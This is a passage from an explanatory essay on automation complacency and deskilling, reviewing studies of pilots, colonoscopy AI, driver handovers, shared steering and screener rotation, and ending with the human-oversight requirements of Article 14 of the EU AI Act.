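Regulation has a gap at the higher levels of autonomy. The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and Yang and colleagues note that a robot at Level 5, and possibly Level 4, would be a device that practises medicine. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot and the medical profession could license it, as it does human surgeons. A licence would set a standard of competence, but a robot can't pay damages or lose its livelihood, so the law would still need a person or a company to hold responsible.

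Dividing blame fairly requires a record of who was in control. The logs from the rabbit experiment recorded whether a person or the network was moving the arms at each moment. A hospital that kept similar logs during operations on patients, along with the approved plan and any on-screen warnings, could find out whether an injury came from the surgeon's plan, the robot's execution or a late attempt to take over.

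## Keeping the supervisor skilled and engaged

A surgeon or driver who takes over from a machine has to do the job properly, perhaps after months of watching the machine do it. Bainbridge argued that skills would fade in people who only monitor. Researchers have since looked for this loss in airline pilots and in doctors who use AI.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off.

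The pilots could still fly by hand. Without either aid, they kept to their course on 47 of 48 assignments during the arrival. There was no significant difference between hand-flying and using the autopilot during the arrival and approach. Pilots had more trouble holding their speed during the climb after an abandoned landing, which was the busiest phase.

The pilots did worse at the thinking that supports flying. Without the navigation computer, they had to follow a chart, work out their position from radio beacons, and set up each step themselves. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but only one of the 16 completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

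The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced faults in the instruments. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many struggled to diagnose the problem. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on it, yet five never checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 came close to a stall, and half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

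About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they let their thoughts drift. That may be right, but the study had only 16 pilots, and inattentive people may simply make more mistakes.

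Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment cannot prove that automation weakened their skills. But its results fit a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which trainees kept most of their hand-eye skill after four months without flying but forgot much of the procedure. If driving is similar, someone who has let a car drive itself for a year will still be able to steer, but may be worse at working out what is about to go wrong.

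### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like one. Doctors still search the picture themselves instead of only monitoring the software, but those who get used to the boxes might search less well without them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations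 done without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors might find less because they are busier or because they are seeing different patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

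The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the rate before AI arrived. If the software helps at all, something else may have been lowering detection both with and without AI, though a loss of skill bigger than the software's benefit would produce the same numbers. The study also found no fall in advanced adenomas per examination, so it does not show that patients came to harm.

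Three months is a very short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so a change of habit seems more likely to me than forgetting. A doctor who had the boxes one day may search less thoroughly without them the next.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar, that people who come to rely on such software grow less motivated and less focused without it.

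A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), gave a different result. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
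|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń: experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI days |
| Pedersen: experienced (larger polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI had gone |
| Pedersen: less experienced (larger polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI had gone |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. The software had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any loss may fade after the software is removed.

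*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a three-year study at a single centre, calls the results reassuring. Detection without AI did not decline, but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel-cancer detection, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent, and current evidence does not support a much firmer conclusion.

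### Giving control back for a while

An obvious remedy for prolonged monitoring is to have supervisors do the task by hand from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automated routine monitoring the engines. Everyone was poor at catching the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the routine took over again. They caught significantly more failures afterwards than people who had only monitored, and the improvement lasted into the final half-hour session.

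That is a good result for ten minutes, though nobody tested whether it lasts until the next day. The length of the manual period also matters. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), a review by Christopher Cabrall and colleagues, describes an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) that switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but worked harder, and the researchers concluded that very short cycles disrupt a person who has several tasks.

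Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. They controlled the car better when the automation switched off on a fixed schedule than when it switched off because they had looked away. Distraction is therefore a poor trigger for returning control to the driver.

Under the earlier formula for harm, f × m + i × k, extra handovers reduce harm only if they improve monitoring enough to prevent more crashes than they cause. One extra handover an hour at 65 miles an hour adds about 15,400 handovers per million miles. If one in 15,400 ends in a crash, better monitoring would have to prevent more than one crash per million miles. A factory can return work to people at much lower risk, as Toyota does with some of its forging.

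### Sharing the steering wheel

Instead of taking turns, the driver and the car can steer at the same time. In haptic shared control, a motor pushes the steering wheel towards the angle the computer prefers, and the driver feels the push and can overpower it. In its simplest form,

motor torque = K × (preferred angle − actual angle)

If K is zero, the driver steers alone. If K is very large, the driver can barely turn the wheel against the motor, and the car in effect steers itself. Designers choose a value in between.

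Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested shared control in a simulator. Drivers steered more safely and with less variation than they did without help. The researchers also expected shared control to preserve engagement, situation awareness and skill better than supervision does, which is plausible because the driver never stops steering. But they did not measure this, and a simulator session is too short to show whether drivers keep their skill.

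This arrangement is less convenient because the driver has to keep working. Drivers can also come to rely on the motor. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues in which continuous steering help had harmful after-effects of this kind. Help that came only when the car strayed too far avoided them.

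### A question every few minutes

Drivers already entertain themselves on long journeys, and the car might be able to entertain them more safely. In Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding*, 117 students watched a 45-minute video of a drive and pressed a key whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line. Of the 1,350 oncoming cars, 68 crossed it. During the drive, a recorded voice asked one group eight easy questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. It asked another group eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55. The rest got no questions.

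The students given general questions missed about 2% of the dangerous cars, or between one and two each, while the other two groups missed about 5.5%, or nearly four each. In the group given general questions, detection fell between the first and second quarters of the drive and then levelled off, while in the other groups it fell again in the third quarter. The questions did not make responses faster, and all three groups responded slightly more slowly as the drive went on.

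Mishler and Chen think questions about driving didn't help because students had to search the roadside for the answers when they were supposed to be watching for cars. A question about January didn't require them to look away. This explanation also fits earlier studies in which added tasks did harm, because those tasks tended to be continuous, load the memory and overlap with the watching.

A carmaker could add eight spoken questions very cheaply. But the study never asked a question while a dangerous car was present, and a system on a real road cannot ensure that. Nobody knows whether the benefit would last through a month of commuting, and many owners would presumably have turned the voice off by then. The result does not justify films or phone games, which occupy the eyes.

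### Test events and shorter watches

Another way to deal with rare events is to make them more frequent, as airport security does. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught or missed the test image.

Jeremy Wolfe's group, whose volunteers missed so many rare tools in simulated luggage, tried several ways of reducing those misses (2007). Most failed, but a short burst of images in which tools were common, with feedback on each answer, helped volunteers miss fewer tools in the next stretch, when tools were rare again and the feedback stopped. The burst lowered their threshold for reporting a tool without making them better at recognising one, so they also raised more false alarms. These volunteers were not screeners, and few published studies compare screeners who receive inserted images with those who don't.

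Inserted events can also measure m, the chance that a supervisor misses a failure, and this use may be more valuable. A robotaxi company could mix old requests with known answers into the live ones it sends its assistants. By the rule of three used earlier, an assistant who gets 100 of these right in a row probably has an error rate below 3% on questions of that kind. That figure will be somewhat too low for work without tests, because the tests make trouble more common. Factories can put marked defective parts on the line if somebody makes sure to remove them afterwards. Inserted events are much less attractive on a motorway, because a driver might brake hard for a hazard that isn't there.

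Rotation instead shortens each person's watch. In Mackworth's research, observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the decline in detection that others showed over two hours. EU aviation rules normally limit security screeners to 20 minutes of continuously viewing X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes of other work or rest. The exact limit looks rather arbitrary, since Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found little sign that professional screeners' detection fell during an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks.

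Rotating supervisors requires more staff, and each person taking over doesn't know what has been happening. This hardly matters when screening luggage, because each bag can be judged separately. It matters a lot in a control room, which is why the operators Bainbridge described came in early. Rotation isn't possible for a driver who is alone in the car.

### Practising failures

People who have seen a machine fail may check it more carefully. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated industrial process using a program that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the program make wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that it could be wrong. Those who had seen the errors checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, but the training did not reliably stop people from following wrong diagnoses.

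Explaining a car's limits to drivers is not always enough. Volvo's test-track drivers drove into a rubbish bag even after half an hour of training on what the car could not detect. Experiencing failures seems to work better, but it costs more to provide than an explanation in an owner's manual.

Practice can also be too predictable. In Casner's experiment, the seven pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the faulty instruments no better than those who never did. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't carry over to others. In a simulator experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018), pilots who had trained with varied, unpredictable problems coped better with a surprise than pilots who had practised in a predictable order, though they found the training harder. Airlines and hospitals can pay for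 simulator time, but most car owners never train in a simulator.

### Better monitors or no monitors

Most of these remedies keep the person in a monitoring role and try to make them better at it. Cabrall's 2019 review sorts such ideas into six approaches and counts how many influential studies of people and automation recommend each. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Approach | Example | Share of studies |
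|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Skip Level 2 | Under about 5% |
| Reduce the amount of supervision | Return control at intervals | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels to the person | Share the steering | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward people | Practise failures | About 50% |
| Support the person's thinking | Show what the machine is about to do | About 70% or more |
| Use the task and surroundings | Adapt the help to the traffic | About 70% or more |

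Abolishing monitoring may still be the best approach, even though researchers recommend it least often. The shares measure how often researchers recommend each approach, not how well it works, and people who study how to improve monitoring are unlikely to suggest getting rid of it.

The case for abolishing passive supervision is that decades of research have found people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and each remedy so far is partial, short-lived or untested on the road. Banks and colleagues (2018), whom the review quotes, watched videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads and saw signs of complacency. They argue that the driver should either drive, with help on steering or speed but never both, or not drive at all, which means going straight to Level 4.

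The reply is that a machine without a human fallback has to deal with its own failures. In the formula, nobody catches anything, so m becomes 1. Leaving aside harmful interventions, removing the person breaks even when

new failure rate = old failure rate × m

The worse people are at monitoring a machine, the less it has to improve before it can run as safely without them. If supervisors miss 20% of failures, the machine has to fail five times less often, but if they miss only 0.1%, it has to fail 1,000 times less often. It also needs somewhere safe to stop, which Waymo's cars lacked when they blocked San Francisco's junctions during the power cut. Until Level 4 cars are widely available, dropping Level 2 means more driving by hand, and nobody has shown which of the two is safer.

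A third possibility is for the person to drive while the machine watches the person. In a 2020 experiment, Cabrall and colleagues had 91 students use a desktop driving simulator while doing a memory task on a laptop beside it. Some supervised a Level 2 car, some drove unaided, and some drove a car that took over when they looked away for too long. A fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle appeared during the drive, and the Level 2 car would hit both unless the student acted.

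The supervisors looked away more than the students who drove, and more of them failed to respond to the obstacles. Keeping a hand on the wheel helped, although it had made no clear difference on Volvo's test track. Students with the backup also kept to the road better than those who drove unaided. They disliked a backup that took over every time they looked away, but were happier with one that took over only when the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

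In half of the backup groups, the car did not show when it had taken over, and the students believed they were driving an ordinary car. Hiding the takeovers caused no appreciable harm, but each drive lasted less than three minutes. An owner would discover the backup within weeks, and might then look away more often, relying on the car to step in. Automatic emergency braking is a simple backup of this kind, and unlike Level 2 systems, it has repeatedly reduced crashes.

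### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law has chosen to improve the monitors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
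- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 covers only some of these machines. It applies to AI in a medical device if the device needs assessment by an outside body. That could include a surgical robot that plans its own cuts, but not one that contains no AI. Under the July 2026 amendments, AI requirements for machinery now come through machinery's own regulation. Road vehicles have separate approval rules, so Article 14 does not apply directly to a Level 2 car, where the supervisor has the least training and often the least time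 to react.

Those amendments also postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the Act's other high-risk uses, such as recruitment software.

It is good that a law mentions over-reliance, but being aware of it is weak protection. In the 2008 experiment, people who had only heard that the program could be wrong checked it less than those who had seen it fail. Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate for overseers. To show that people can oversee its system, a manufacturer could insert known errors and publish how many its users catch.
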